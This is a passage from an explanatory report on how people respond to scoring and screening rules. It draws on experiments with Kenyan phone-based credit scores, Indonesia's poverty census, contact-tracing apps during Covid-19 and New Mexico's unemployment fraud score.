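Participants who saw only the target had to work out what a high earner's phone use looks like. On average, they made about 5 fewer calls and sent 12 more texts, although the rule rewarded more calls and fewer texts. Those who saw the rule made about 14 more calls and sent 17 fewer texts. None of these four averages is statistically distinguishable from zero, but Björkegren and colleagues found the same pattern across all the traits. They estimated that 75% of changes went in the rewarded direction when people could see the rule,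 compared with 38.5% when they couldn't. Among people who couldn't see the rule, 21% of the changes were significantly in the wrong direction.

People who do not know the rule may still respond, and a best-response model gets even the direction of their response wrong. Assuming that people would behave as they did in ordinary weeks was the better way to predict which hidden rules would have large errors, while the strategic model did better for disclosed rules. These results are little evidence of how long people stay ignorant of a rule. Each challenge ran for less than a week, whereas real borrowers have years to share what they learn about a rule. The researchers also made sure that nobody who had seen a rule for some trait later faced a hidden rule for the same trait.

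### Televisions in the Indonesian poverty census

The Kenyan app recorded phone use directly, so participants had to make the calls to get paid for them. Poverty programmes often rely on what people tell an interviewer, so applicants can lie. Every three or four years, Indonesia sends interviewers to about 25 million households to ask about their housing and possessions. It then applies a secret formula to the answers to determine who is eligible for benefits such as cash transfers and health insurance.

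For *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) worked with the government to vary the census questionnaire in 2015. In some of the 34 provinces, chosen at random, the census asked about flat-screen televisions. In the others, it asked about the number of rooms in the home. A separate random draw determined whether it asked about active SIM cards or modern toilets.

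The formula ignored the new questions, but households had no way to know that. Officials had held meetings in every village to explain that the census would decide who got benefits. Families could also expect to be asked the same questions again, because 26 of the 29 asset questions from the 2011 census had come back in 2015. If households fully understood the formula, it would act like a tax of about 15% on their consumption, since each sign of a higher living standard brings them closer to losing their benefits. A family worried about losing benefits might put off buying a television.

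About six months after the census, a separate national survey asked some 300,000 households in all provinces about their televisions. Households were 15% less likely to report owning a flat-screen television where the census had asked about televisions. (The 2020 paper on the Kenyan experiment cites an earlier figure of 16%.) Only about 11% of households had one, so the drop was one or two households in a hundred. A year later the difference had disappeared.

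Banerjee and colleagues checked whether those households had really gone without televisions by obtaining sales figures from a market research firm whose retailers sold 85 to 90% of large flat-screens. Sales had not fallen where the census had asked about televisions. They attribute at most an estimated 4% of the drop in reported ownership to a change in actual ownership, and the rest to underreporting. People did not report fewer SIM cards, and phone company records showed no fall in active ones, though this estimate is less precise.

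The result probably reflects how much easier it is to hide an asset than to do without it. A household can tell an interviewer that it has no television, or throw a tarp over the television when she arrives, and still use it afterward. A decision-maker who sees only the answer loses the same information either way, but actually going without assets would do more harm, because households that avoided livestock, phones or decent toilets to look poor would become poorer or sicker.

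Some households also lied about their televisions in a survey that had no influence on benefits. They gained nothing, because the agencies that select beneficiaries cannot see identifiable answers from that survey, and they distorted data that the government uses to calculate poverty rates. They evidently had a rough idea that admitting to a television was risky, and acted on it even where it made no difference.

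We can't tell from the experiment how many households lied to the census, because the census asked about televisions only in the treatment provinces, so there are no other answers to compare theirs with. The experiment also doesn't show that people never change what they own. When Britain taxed houses by their windows, a rule anyone could understand, owners boarded windows up. Indonesia's formula was secret and used 34 characteristics, so a household could not know what it would gain by giving up a television. The response may be larger where people know the formula. In Colombia, manipulation followed the release of the poverty formula to local officials.

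### Mistakes with the rule in plain view

People may use a scoring rule badly even when they can see all of it. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) asked 100 online participants to help a relative apply to college. Participants had ten hours to divide among the parts of the application, and a bar chart showed how much weight an AI system gave each part. Some saw only a résumé and a cover letter, while others also saw an interview and a LinkedIn profile. The weights were either similar or very unequal. Each hour spent on a part raised its score by 5 points for the first four hours, 2.5 for the next four, and 1 after that.

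When the weights were similar, 35 of 52 participants found an optimal way to divide their time. When the weights were unequal, only 6 of 48 did. Most spread their time too evenly. When there were four parts with unequal weights, participants spent about four hours too few on the most important one, and 18 of 24 spent time on the LinkedIn profile, where every hour was wasted. Some also favoured whichever part had the lower starting score, even when its weight was no higher.

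Ebrahimi and colleagues model the main error with a formula from research on how people misjudge probabilities. A person treats a weight of z as if it were

p(z) = exp(−(−ln z)^γ),

where γ = 1 means no distortion and lower values mean more. The answers with two unequal parts imply a γ of at most 0.64. Suppose the résumé comes first on the chart and counts for 75%, and the cover letter for 25%. At γ = 0.64 she sees this as about 64% and 36%. A fifth hour on the résumé earns half as many points as a first hour on the letter, so it is the better choice only if the résumé has more than twice the weight. It actually has three times the weight, but to her it seems to have less than twice. She therefore spends six hours on the résumé and four on the letter, when eight and two would be best.

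In this example the mistake reduces her gain by 1.25 points out of a possible 25, or 5%, so counting wrong answers makes people look worse at responding than they are. The participants were also advising an imaginary relative for an hourly wage, and someone with a real loan at stake might take more care.

### Setting a threshold for people who miss it

Small mistakes matter more under a threshold, because an applicant who stops just short of it gets nothing. A participant in Kenya who made half of the rewarded calls still got half of the reward for them.

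*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) points out that perfect best responses to a threshold would be easy to spot. If the lender in the earlier example set her threshold at 7, everyone who started between 5 and 7 would move to exactly 7, leaving a gap below the threshold and a cluster at it. American credit scores from 2003 show no such gap or cluster around 620, a common cut-off for the best loan rates, although lenders did not all use the same cut-off. The distribution of restaurant ratings on Yelp also doesn't jump at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star.

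On New York's high school exams, an unusually large number of marks fell just above the pass mark because teachers adjusted them while grading. This pattern disappeared after grading reforms in 2012. The teachers knew the pass mark and had full control over the marks they gave, as the best-response model assumes. Students had much less control over the marks they received.

Jagadeesan and colleagues propose an alternative, the *noisy response* model, in which each person responds optimally to a slightly wrong version of the rule and the errors average out to zero. They allow for wasted effort partly because the Kenyan experiment found that people sometimes change their features in the wrong direction.

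In the lender's example, applicants will still raise their scores by up to two points to get a loan, but noise now makes half of them think the threshold is one point lower than it is, and half think it is one point higher. Those who think it is lower stop too early, so they get a loan only if they started above the true threshold. Those who think it is higher aim too high, and some who could have reached the true threshold give up.

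| Threshold | Wrong decisions, perfect responses | Wrong decisions, noisy responses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 5% |
| 6 | 10% | 5% |
| 7 | 0% | 15% |

When responses are noisy, the lender does best with a threshold anywhere between 5 and 6. A threshold of 7, which is best when responses are perfect, would turn away 15% of all applicants, every one of whom would have repaid. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who expects noisy responses should set a less strict threshold than one who expects perfect responses, and in their simulations the best threshold becomes less strict as noise increases. They also prove that, within a broad class of models of behaviour, assuming perfect responses leads to the rule with the highest social burden, which in this example falls on creditworthy applicants.

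Noise can help or hurt the lender. If she ignored gaming and kept her threshold at 5, noise cuts her errors from 20% to 5%. But if she correctly anticipated perfect responses, she would have made no errors without noise, and with it she cannot get below 5%. In a more general model, Ebrahimi and colleagues also find that a firm unaware of people's misperceptions gains when these mostly stop unqualified applicants from reaching the threshold, and loses when they mostly stop qualified ones.

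The best-response model is most accurate about the direction in which people change their behavior and which features they change most. People who can see a rule mostly move in the direction it rewards, change easy features more than hard ones, and lie when that is easier than changing anything. The model's assumptions that people know the rule and hit its threshold exactly are much less accurate. A decision-maker should therefore put less weight on features that some people can change much more easily than others, treat unverified answers as among the easiest features to change, and be wary of raising a threshold to the level that would stop someone who games the rule perfectly. Differences in how easily people can change their features deserve as much attention as the average difficulty. When Björkegren and colleagues removed the unexplained differences in gaming ability from their model,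 it predicted the errors of the disclosed rules no better than a model in which nobody responded.

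## Why people hide information, and what happened in contact tracing

The Indonesian households that denied owning a television gave interviewers a false answer. People can often get the same result by not answering, because the decision-maker then has to choose how to count the missing answer.

### What to do with a blank

Suppose the lender again rates banking histories from 0 to 10, and people rated 5 or above would repay. Ana is rated 8 and Ben is rated 3. Chloe has just moved to the country and has no rating, but she would repay as reliably as someone rated 7.

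Software commonly replaces a missing value with the average of the known ones, which here is 5.5. Chloe then gets a loan, as she should. But Ben can withhold his record, also be counted as a 5.5, and get a loan he will default on. If the lender counts every blank as 0, Ben gains nothing by hiding his record, but Chloe loses her loan. The lender can't avoid making one of these mistakes, because Ben and Chloe can hand in identical forms.

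The better rule depends on how many applicants are like Ben and how many are like Chloe. Accepting blanks amounts to accepting everyone, including those who would default. Refusing blanks wrongly turns away only people who would repay but have no record. If everyone had a record, refusing blanks would wrongly turn away no one, and all applicants would have to show their ratings.

Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2021) study the same problem with many features in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*. Their main example is American college applicants, who can take either or both of two admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT, and may leave out a score that would hurt them. They call a rule *truthful* if nobody can do better by leaving something out, that is, if f(x) ≥ f(x′) whenever x′ is x with some features removed, where f is 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal. A college can do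 as well using only truthful rules, because if another rule accepts people who hide a bad score, a truthful rule can accept the same people with the score showing.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues prove that every truthful rule consists of one or more separate checks, and that passing any one of them is enough. Each check uses a fixed set of features and fails anyone who lacks one of them. For example, a college might accept everyone with a high SAT score and everyone with fairly good scores on both tests. An extra score can help an applicant pass another check, but it can't make them fail one they would otherwise pass.

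This structure can exclude good applicants. In the paper's numerical example, the college would like to accept people who took only the ACT and did well. But it would then also have to accept people with a high ACT score who did badly on the SAT and withheld that score. The most accurate truthful rule accepts only applicants with a high SAT score.

One of the paper's methods adapts logistic regression, a standard technique that adds up weighted features. It codes every feature as a number that is never negative, counts a blank as zero, and uses no negative weights, so leaving something out can never raise a person's score. The researchers tested it on four sets of credit records, after deleting a fifth of the values at random to represent innocent gaps. The table compares it with an ordinary logistic regression that fills blanks with the average or most common value. Half the applicants in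 each set were creditworthy, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Credit records | Ordinary method, nobody hides anything | Ordinary method, people hide what hurts them | Truthful method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.9% | 72.3% | 80.5% |
| Germany | 65.9% | 55.4% | 65.3% |
| Poland | 78.3% | 50.3% | 77.3% |
| Taiwan | 69.7% | 50.1% | 66.7% |

The truthful method is 0.4 to 3 percentage points less accurate if everyone would have been honest anyway, but 8 to 27 points more accurate if people hide whatever hurts them. But when the researchers used only four features, filling in missing values with averages worked about as well as their most consistent truthful method on the Australian and Polish records, because the average values there happened to count against the applicant. The results also come from simulated hiding, in which applicants always found the best information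 to leave out.

These accuracy figures also don't show who the errors affect. Krishnaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may hurt people with more missing data, such as immigrants without a credit history. They consider this partly inevitable, because if one person can be accepted without providing any data, everyone can.

### From a positive test to a quarantine

A lender can require a record before paying out, and a benefit agency can require a statement of earnings. Contact tracing has the opposite default. People are free to go out if the health service knows nothing about them, so missing data counts as "not exposed", the best value they could have. Treating missing data as the worst value would mean keeping everyone at home who could not prove that they had avoided infected people. Masel, Petrie and colleagues (2023) point out in *Combatting SARS-CoV-2 With Digital Contact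 Tracing and Notification* that a general stay-at-home order does this, since it treats everybody as possibly exposed.

Some governments applied a milder version. India required smartphone owners to have its tracing app to move freely in public, and the number of users rose sharply. Singapore made its app, or a small electronic token, the only way to check in at public venues. The tokens were for people without smartphones, who would otherwise have been in Chloe's position.

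In manual tracing, a tracer phones someone who has tested positive and asks them to name the people they have recently been close to. Tracing apps replace that person's memory with Bluetooth signals that nearby phones exchange. Most apps used in the Covid-19 pandemic did *binary* tracing, in which the app sent no warning until a user tested positive and then told all of that user's recent contacts to quarantine. The warning often came too late, because people tend to be most infectious before they have symptoms and a test result takes a day or more. Binary tracing also sent many healthy people into quarantine.

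Bengio, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Infectiousness for Proactive Contact Tracing*, proposed replacing the single alarm with a graded prediction. A neural network on each phone would estimate how infectious its owner had been on each of the past 14 days. Its inputs would be

- the owner's age, sex, medical conditions and habits such as smoking, if she chose to enter them;
- her symptoms and test results for each day;
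- the risk messages that her phone had received from the phones of people she had met.

The app would use today's estimate to choose a recommendation level. Level 0 meant no restrictions, level 1 meant the general precautions of summer 2020, and the highest level meant full quarantine. The app would also send each earlier day's estimate to the people she had met that day. Each message held only four bits, enough for 16 risk levels, to reveal as little as possible about her.

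Say Dana has lunch with Emil on Monday and starts coughing on Thursday. When she enters the cough in her app, her phone raises its estimate of how infectious she was on Monday and sends Emil's phone a new risk level. His app recalculates his risk and may advise him to see fewer people, even though neither of them has taken a test yet. It may also warn people he has met since Monday.

Bengio and colleagues tested graded tracing on 3,000 simulated people over 50 days, with 60% of them using the app. At the same level of social contact, binary tracing lowered the reproduction number (the average number of people each infected person infects) by 12% compared with no tracing. Two versions of graded tracing lowered it by 25% and 31%, and far fewer healthy people were told to quarantine. But the researchers estimated that for 60% of the population to use the app, about 84% of smartphone owners would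 have to install it.

In the runs that produced the training data, the simulated people had between a 10% and 60% chance of failing to report some of their symptoms. They had between a 1% and 5% chance of ignoring the app's advice and behaving as they had before the pandemic, and at most a 3% chance of breaking quarantine after testing positive themselves.

These rates did not depend on what the app did with the answers, so the simulation represents forgetfulness better than strategy. The graded app is not truthful in Krishnaswamy and colleagues' sense, because a reported cough can lead to stricter advice and an unreported one cannot. Someone who needs to work on Friday does better by not reporting the cough. Under binary tracing, only a test result had such consequences. But graded advice is often milder than quarantine, which might make people more willing to report symptoms. The simulation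 doesn't show which effect would be larger.

### A quarantine game with 731 players

In *The economic and health impacts of contact tracing and quarantine programs*, Barak, Gallo and Langtry (2022) used an online experiment to measure how people respond when tracing or quarantine is compulsory. They recruited 731 Americans to play a game in groups of about a dozen. In each round, players chose a level of economic activity between 0 and 100 and earned one point per unit. More activity raised a player's risk of catching and spreading a simulated Covid-19, and players lost 150 points each time they were infected.

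Players could join a tracing scheme for free, and the scheme alerted a third of the members who had been exposed. Players who got an alert could quarantine in the next round, which set their activity to zero. The researchers compared six versions of the game. In four, tracing and quarantine were each either optional or mandatory. The fifth had neither. In the sixth, both were optional, but players outside quarantine could not reduce their activity.

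When joining the scheme and quarantining were both optional, 80% of players joined on average and 52% of those alerted went into quarantine. This is more cooperation than a best-response model predicts. The alerts were never false and exposure always led to infection, so an alerted player was going to fall ill whatever she did. Quarantine cost her a round's earnings and protected only other players.

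Some players used the alerts in the opposite way, to find out when they could be less careful. Nobody could catch the disease two rounds in a row, so a player who knew she was infected could go out without risk to herself. Alerted players who did not quarantine raised their activity by about 4 points out of 100.

Making quarantine mandatory while leaving tracing optional cut participation in tracing by about 14 percentage points. Joining now meant agreeing in advance to quarantine, which a purely selfish player would never have done. Most players still joined, so the best-response model correctly predicted that participation would fall but greatly overstated by how much.

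The table shows the share of exposed players who ended up in quarantine, calculated by multiplying the average rates of joining, being alerted and quarantining. The last column gives the researchers' estimate of how much the infection rate at the start of the outbreak differed from the rate in the version where joining and quarantining were both optional.

| Tracing | Quarantine after an alert | Exposed players who quarantined | Difference in infection rate |
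|---|---|---|---|
| Optional | Optional | 14% | |
| Optional | Mandatory | 22% | +0.2 points |
| Mandatory | Optional | 17% | −3.5 points |
| Mandatory | Mandatory | 33% | −6.4 points |

Only the last difference is statistically significant, and it grew over time. Players also earned the most, after the cost of infections, when both were mandatory. Economic activity was about the same across these versions. Having both optional was still better than having neither.

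Barak and colleagues conclude that mandatory quarantine adds nothing if tracing stays optional, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Although fewer players took part in tracing, more of the exposed players should still have been quarantined than when both measures were optional. A proportional drop in infections would have been about 2.7 points, which is within the experiment's margin of error, so the experiment could have missed it.

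Players also benefited from one another's caution. Self-described conservatives joined the tracing scheme 62% of the time, compared with 77% for liberals. Conservatives were more active and caught the disease more often, yet they earned about 6 points more per round than liberals, partly because the more careful players kept infections down.

The game leaves out most of the ways people can hide information. Players did not have to take a test or name a friend, and the software enforced mandatory quarantine automatically. No real government can enforce quarantine so completely. A real alert is also much less certain to mean infection. In England and Wales in late 2020, only about 5–7% of the people notified by the tracing app later reported a positive test, so most of those who stayed at home were probably protecting nobody. Players also lost only a few cents by quarantining, so their choices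 are weak evidence of how people would act if they stood to lose ten days' wages.

### Tests not taken and contacts not named

A government can order infected people to isolate more easily than it can make them notice symptoms and book a test. In 2020, British policy makers asked whether isolation should be a legal duty. In *Engagement and adherence trade-offs for SARS-CoV-2 contact tracing*, Lucas, Davis and colleagues (2021) modelled what would happen if enforcement discouraged people from coming forward. They simulated outbreaks that began with 20 cases under continued social distancing, and counted how often these grew to more than 2,000 cases.

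| People who isolate when asked | People with symptoms who come forward | Risk of a large outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 6% |
| 30% | 10% | 7% |
| 70% | 10% | 6% |
| 70% | 50% | 1.5% |

If enforcement raised isolation from 10% to 70% and reduced reporting only from 70% to 50%, it would cut the risk by three-quarters. If reporting fell to 10%, the risk would be as high as before. Lucas and colleagues also considered people who swab themselves carelessly at home because they don't want a positive result. This offset less of the benefit of isolation than the drop in reporting did. Even if the share of infections that tests detected fell from 65% to 35%, raising isolation from 10% to 70% would still halve the risk.

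The trade-off between isolation and reporting was an assumption. On 28 September 2020, the government introduced fines for people who broke isolation after testing positive or after a call from a tracer. Lucas and colleagues doubted that anyone could separate the effect of the fines from the effects of the many other rule changes at the time.

People were already avoiding or missing tests before the fines. In British surveys from March to August 2020, cited by Lucas and colleagues, only 12% of those with Covid symptoms in the past week had requested a test. Fear of fines can't explain this, though fear of having to isolate may explain part of it. Some people also did not recognise their symptoms, and others could not easily get a test.

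In the same surveys, only 11% of the people whom tracers had contacted said they had not left home at all in the following 14 days. *Understanding adherence to self-isolation in the first phase of the COVID-19 pandemic* gives somewhat higher figures for complete isolation in Britain, about 25% in March 2020 and 18% by August. *Engagement with daily testing instead of self-isolating in contacts of confirmed cases* points out that such measures count a single minor lapse as failure, even if it put hardly anyone at risk. These figures show that full compliance was rare, but someone who went out once for milk may have avoided nearly all risky contact.

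Refusals to name contacts are harder to measure, because there is no record of an unnamed contact. In one week of June 2020, English tracers reached 70% of the people referred to them, and 74% (presumably of those reached) gave details of at least one contact. The other 26% may have had no contacts to name, and some of the 74% may have left people out. People had reasons to withhold names, such as embarrassment or wanting to spare a friend from quarantine, but they may also have forgotten someone or not known a stranger's name.

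The tracing app gives better evidence, because it asked every user who tested positive for permission to alert their contacts. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) estimates that only 40–55% agreed. The alerts were anonymous and the phone already had the list of contacts, so forgetfulness can't explain the refusals, and embarrassment probably played a smaller part. In Singapore, 70–80% agreed. Masel and colleagues suggest that some British users wanted to avoid sending friends and family into unpaid quarantine, while others distrusted the promise of anonymity or said no in a stressful moment. Nobody seems to have established how common each motive was.

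### Deleting the app

In July 2021, infections in Britain rose steeply and the app told more than 600,000 people to isolate. Newspapers called it the "pingdemic". The online magazine VICE reported that, in a survey by the polling firm YouGov, one in ten users had deleted the app. In VICE's own Instagram poll of more than 18,000 followers, 42% said they had deleted it to avoid being "pinged". The Instagram poll is weak evidence about the country as a whole, because the respondents were followers of a youth magazine who chose to answer.

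According to Kendall and colleagues, the number of phones with contact tracing switched on fell 24%, from a peak of 13.9 million in late June 2021 to 10.6 million by late September. Some users left because they had stopped trusting the app, rather than to hide information. VICE interviewed several, including one who got two alerts within a week and another who suspected that the app was picking up passers-by across the street. News coverage had also turned hostile. The 24% is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of users who left to avoid quarantine during those months, and it excludes people who kept the app but ignored it.

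Deleting the app to escape quarantine was odd, because its alerts had no legal force. Only a call from a tracer created a duty to isolate. In a best-response model, a warning that a person is free to ignore can't make her worse off, and in the American game even selfish players had a use for it. The British users who deleted the app may have preferred not to know because they expected to feel obliged to obey, or worried that an employer would find out. They may also have been the users most likely to stay at home if alerted. If so, the app lost a larger share of its effect than of its users.

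Deletion may also have distorted the evidence on how well the app worked. In May 2021, users who had received an alert were about 26 times as likely to report a positive test as a random adult was to test positive. This ratio was much lower in June and July, mainly because infection had become more common among everyone else. But Kendall and colleagues suspect that some users also deleted the app after an alert and before testing positive, so their infections never entered its records and correct alerts looked like false alarms.

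### Whether paying people to isolate helped

If people hide information because isolation is expensive, paying them should make them more open. Britain offered a support payment to people on low incomes who could not work from home and would lose earnings by isolating. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's November 2026 report on testing and tracing lists insufficient financial and practical support among the reasons people found it hard to comply. Nottingham Trent University's *Financial support and self-isolation* (2026), which describes research submitted to the Inquiry, also calls financial hardship a significant barrier.

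This is good reason to think money mattered, but it doesn't show how many more people isolated because of the payment. To find out, researchers would need to compare people who could get it with similar people who couldn't, such as those just below and just above the income limit. A low rate of isolation could mean that payments don't work, or that they were too small or reached too few people.

The theoretical case for payments is stronger than the case for fines. Both give people a reason to isolate once a tracer has found them, but a fine also gives them a reason to avoid being found. A payment may make them more willing to name a friend who would be paid too. Lucas and colleagues expect economic support to increase isolation without reducing reporting. But the eligibility rules matter. Masel and colleagues note that some European countries paid people whom a human tracer had contacted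 but not those alerted by an app, even if both were equally likely to be infected. Any payment also gives some people a reason to invent an exposure, so claims need to be checked.

### How many infections the app prevented

Kendall and colleagues estimate that the British app prevented about 1 million infections in its first year, along with 44,000 hospital admissions and 9,600 deaths. The plausible range for infections is 450,000 to 1.4 million. With about 7 million alerts, this comes to one infection prevented for every seven. The researchers calculated the daily number by multiplying

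- the number of people alerted;
- the share of them who were infected;
- the share of their infectious period that was left, before they would have learned of the infection in some other way;
- the share of risky contacts that they avoided because of the alert;
- the number of later infections that each avoided infection would have led to.

The app's records helped with the first three but didn't show whether people stayed at home, so the researchers assumed that users cut their risky contacts by 60% until mid-May 2021 and by 40% after that. Using 30% for the first period would halve the estimate for that period. The 60% is compatible with the finding that only 11% of traced people isolated completely, because partial isolation also prevents infections and app users seem to have complied more than other people. But the total isn't evidence that users complied, because the researchers assumed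 compliance when they calculated it.

An accidental experiment provides better evidence that alerts changed behaviour. On 29 October 2020, an update made the app more sensitive, and it began to send 2.9 times as many alerts per reported case. Kendall and colleagues describe an earlier study of the app's first three months, which found that the app's estimated effect on infections increased by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8 after the update. The study estimated that the app reduced cases by 13% overall using a calculation like the one above, and by 24% using a statistical comparison of areas. The higher estimate may include benefits that the calculation misses, or it may reflect other differences between areas with high and low app use.

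Infections fell steeply just after the "pingdemic" of July 2021, and some researchers have suggested that the app's alerts were one cause. If so, the app may have been most useful just as people were deleting it.

### Why small losses add up

Masel and colleagues list six things that must all happen for a tracing app to prevent an infection. The person who spreads the virus and the person who catches it must each have the app, and it must register their meeting. The first person must get a prompt diagnosis, and the app must then alert the second, who must change her behaviour before she infects someone else. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, tracing prevents 0.8⁶ = 26% of onward infections. If each succeeds 40% of the time, it prevents 0.4%.

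Rough British figures give a result nearer the lower end. At its peak, a little under a quarter of the population had the app with tracing switched on. Call it 25%, and suppose that the app registered 80% of the relevant meetings, that half of infected people got a diagnosis, that half of those agreed to alert their contacts, and that an alert prevented 60% of onward infections. Then the app stopped

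0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75%

of onward infections. The 80% is a guess and the 60% is Kendall and colleagues' assumption. The true figure was probably higher, because app users tend to know other app users.

A reduction of less than 1% in each round of infection can lead to a much larger one over time, because each infection that the app prevents also prevents the infections that would have followed from it. If the app cuts the number of people each infected person infects by 0.75%, then after 16 rounds, or about three months, there are 11% fewer new infections. Published estimates of a reduction of 13% or more can therefore be right even though most people did not use the app and many users did not cooperate.

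Adoption counts twice in the multiplication because both people need the app, so doubling it quadruples the effect, whereas doubling compliance only doubles it. This favours giving people reasons to install the app. When the government began requiring people to leave their details at some venues in 2021, the app offered a convenient way to do so, and the number of users rose from about 13.5 million to 18 million.

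Strict enforcement can fail for the same reason. Suppose a fine doubles the share of people who isolate after an alert, but a third fewer people get tested, and the share of those testing positive who agree to alert their contacts falls by a quarter. The overall effect is 2 × ⅔ × ¾ = 1, so the app prevents as many infections as before. Reported cases would fall by a third, which officials could easily mistake for success.

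## Fraud scores in public benefits

When officials find less benefit fraud than they did the year before, claimants may have become more honest, or dishonest claimants may have learned to avoid the checks. A fraud score doesn't show which explanation is right, because its designers train it mainly on fraud that officials have already caught.

### How an agency builds a fraud score

Few agencies publish enough for an outsider to see how data produce a fraud score and how the score affects decisions. New Mexico is a partial exception. Hauser, Greene and DeCelles (2025) studied a system that the state used for unemployment benefits in *Catch me if you can*. Greene works for Deloitte, the consultancy that developed the system with the state.

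Unemployed people in New Mexico claim their benefit every week, mostly online. They are allowed to do occasional paid work, but they must report their earnings, which the state deducts from that week's payment. The score predicts who is hiding earnings.

The labels come from past investigations. The state's computers compare every claim with the wages and new hires that employers report. If the two don't match, the claim goes to an adjudicator, who searches employment records, contacts employers and decides whether the claimant committed fraud. This can take from months to several years. Adjudicators also audit some claims at random.

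In their *Supplementary Information for Catch me if you can*, Hauser and colleagues describe how these decisions were used to build a score. They began with 527,854 past claims from 122,755 people and 310 possible features. A logistic regression kept 70 of the features and used them to predict whether an adjudicator would find fraud. Each new claim then got a score from 1 to 100.

The researchers tested the model on the most recent 30% of the data, which they had not used for training. A randomly chosen fraudulent claim scored higher than a randomly chosen non-fraudulent one 77.9% of the time (an AUC of 0.779), compared with 50% for guessing. Claims that scored 90 or more were fraudulent about 3.6 times as often as claims overall.

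The state keeps the features secret so that claimants can't game them, but the researchers list how many of each type the model used. The model kept only one of 22 features about earlier misreporting or audits, but all 16 about the time and day of the claim. These 16 would be very easy to game. If claims filed late on Sunday got higher scores, a claimant who knew this could wait until Monday.

An agency with limited staff can review the claims with the highest fraud scores first. It also has to decide whether to pay as usual in the meantime, withhold the money until someone has reviewed the claim, or stop paying and leave the claimant to appeal.

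New Mexico used its scores to decide who should see a warning message. This choice matters because even claimants with very high scores are usually honest. According to the state's figures, 98–99% of claimants report their earnings accurately. If 1–2% of claims are fraudulent, and claims scoring 90 or more are fraudulent 3.6 times as often, then about 4–7% of those high-scoring claims are fraudulent. Stopping payment on all of them would hurt at least 13 honest claimants for every dishonest one. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Behavioral analytics help save unemployment insurance funds* (2016) describes how wrongful accusations in other states had led to lawsuits and to claimants losing their benefits.

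### What the labels leave out

A model trained on investigations predicts who will get caught, which may differ from who commits fraud. Suppose 5,000 claimants work occasional warehouse shifts and another 5,000 do odd jobs for cash. In each group, 250 people hide their earnings. Warehouses report wages to the state, so officials catch 200 of the 250 warehouse workers. Hardly anyone reports cash payments, so officials catch only 10 of the 250 cash workers. If the agency counts everyone it didn't catch as honest, its model will rate warehouse workers as 20 times as risky, although the same share of each group cheats.

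Testing the model on held-out records won't reveal the mistake, because the labels in those records came from the same investigations. In this example, the model would have an AUC of 73% on the held-out records, not far below New Mexico's 77.9%. If officials knew about all 500 people who hid earnings, they would find that its true AUC was 50%.

New Mexico's random audits can reach people whom the wage records miss, but the state does few of them. Without any random checks, the problem can get worse over time. Staff review the claims with high scores, so most of the fraud they find is among people who already had high risk scores, and retraining on those cases reinforces the model's tendency to give similar people high scores.

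The labels also fit honest mistakes poorly. Someone who works this week and gets paid next month may think she should report the money when it arrives. Her claim won't match her employer's records, and an adjudicator has to judge whether she meant to deceive. If he calls it fraud, the model will associate similar mistakes with fraud. If he calls it a mistake, her claim goes into the training data with the correct ones, and the model won't help anyone find similar mistakes.

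Mistakes of this kind could be common. According to Drexel LeBow's *New Mexico Department of Workforce Solutions*, an award entry about the state's system, fraud and criminal schemes accounted for less than 5% of more than $4 billion in erroneous unemployment payments. But the rest included payments to people who hadn't properly reported their earnings, and some of them probably did so knowingly. Whether a payment counts as fraud or error depends partly on how hard officials try to establish intent.

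A fraud label also leaves out underpayments, so a model that predicts only fraud isn't designed to flag claimants who receive too little. The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs* reports that British claimants received £4 billion less than they were entitled to, while the government overpaid £9.5 billion.

### Warning messages in New Mexico

In August and September 2016, Hauser and colleagues ran an experiment on everyone who claimed through New Mexico's website. Over three weeks, 9,833 people submitted 22,457 weekly claims. On each claim, they had to say whether they had worked in the previous week. Some claimants, chosen at random, saw a pop-up message if they answered no and submitted the page, while the others saw no message.

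One message told claimants that 98 or 99 out of 100 people in their county reported their earnings accurately. Others warned that misreporting could affect other unemployed people, that the state checked claims, or that fraud carried penalties. Another was a plain reminder. During the experiment, people in the message group got a message regardless of their score, so the researchers could compare claimants with similar scores who did and didn't get one.

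Without a message, 4.4% of claims disclosed some work. The messages raised this by about 0.5 percentage points on average, too little to distinguish from no effect. But the effect varied greatly by score. The middle three rows of the table were calculated from the researchers' regression estimates.

| Fraud score | Disclosed work, no message | Disclosed work, message |
|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 4.5% | 3.9% |
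| 20–39 | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| 40–59 | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| 60–79 | 4.4% | 3.8% |
| 80–100 | 3.5% | 7.1% |

Disclosure doubled among the claimants with the highest scores, and the increase remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Among claimants with scores of 90 and above, disclosure rose from 3.4% to 8.5%. Hauser and colleagues explain that a message can only change the answers of people who have something to disclose. Most claimants don't, so the effect is hard to see in an average over everyone.

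Disclosure is an imperfect measure of honesty. The state audited too few claims during those weeks to show who had told the truth. A claimant who earned $300 and reported $50 would count as having disclosed, and most claimants who reported no earnings had none. Because the researchers assigned the messages at random, a higher disclosure rate in the message group is still reasonable evidence that the group as a whole was more honest.

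The breakdown by score is less reliable than the overall average. The system recalculated each person's score every week, partly from how they used the website, which a message could affect the following week. If the messages pushed some people who disclosed work into the top band, disclosure would rise in that band and fall in the others, even if the messages made nobody more honest. Disclosure was in fact lower in all four of the other bands, which is odd because the message appeared only after someone had already answered no, though this may be due to chance. Sorting people by their scores from before their first message would remove the problem, but the published checks vary the statistical method and the width of the bands, which would not.

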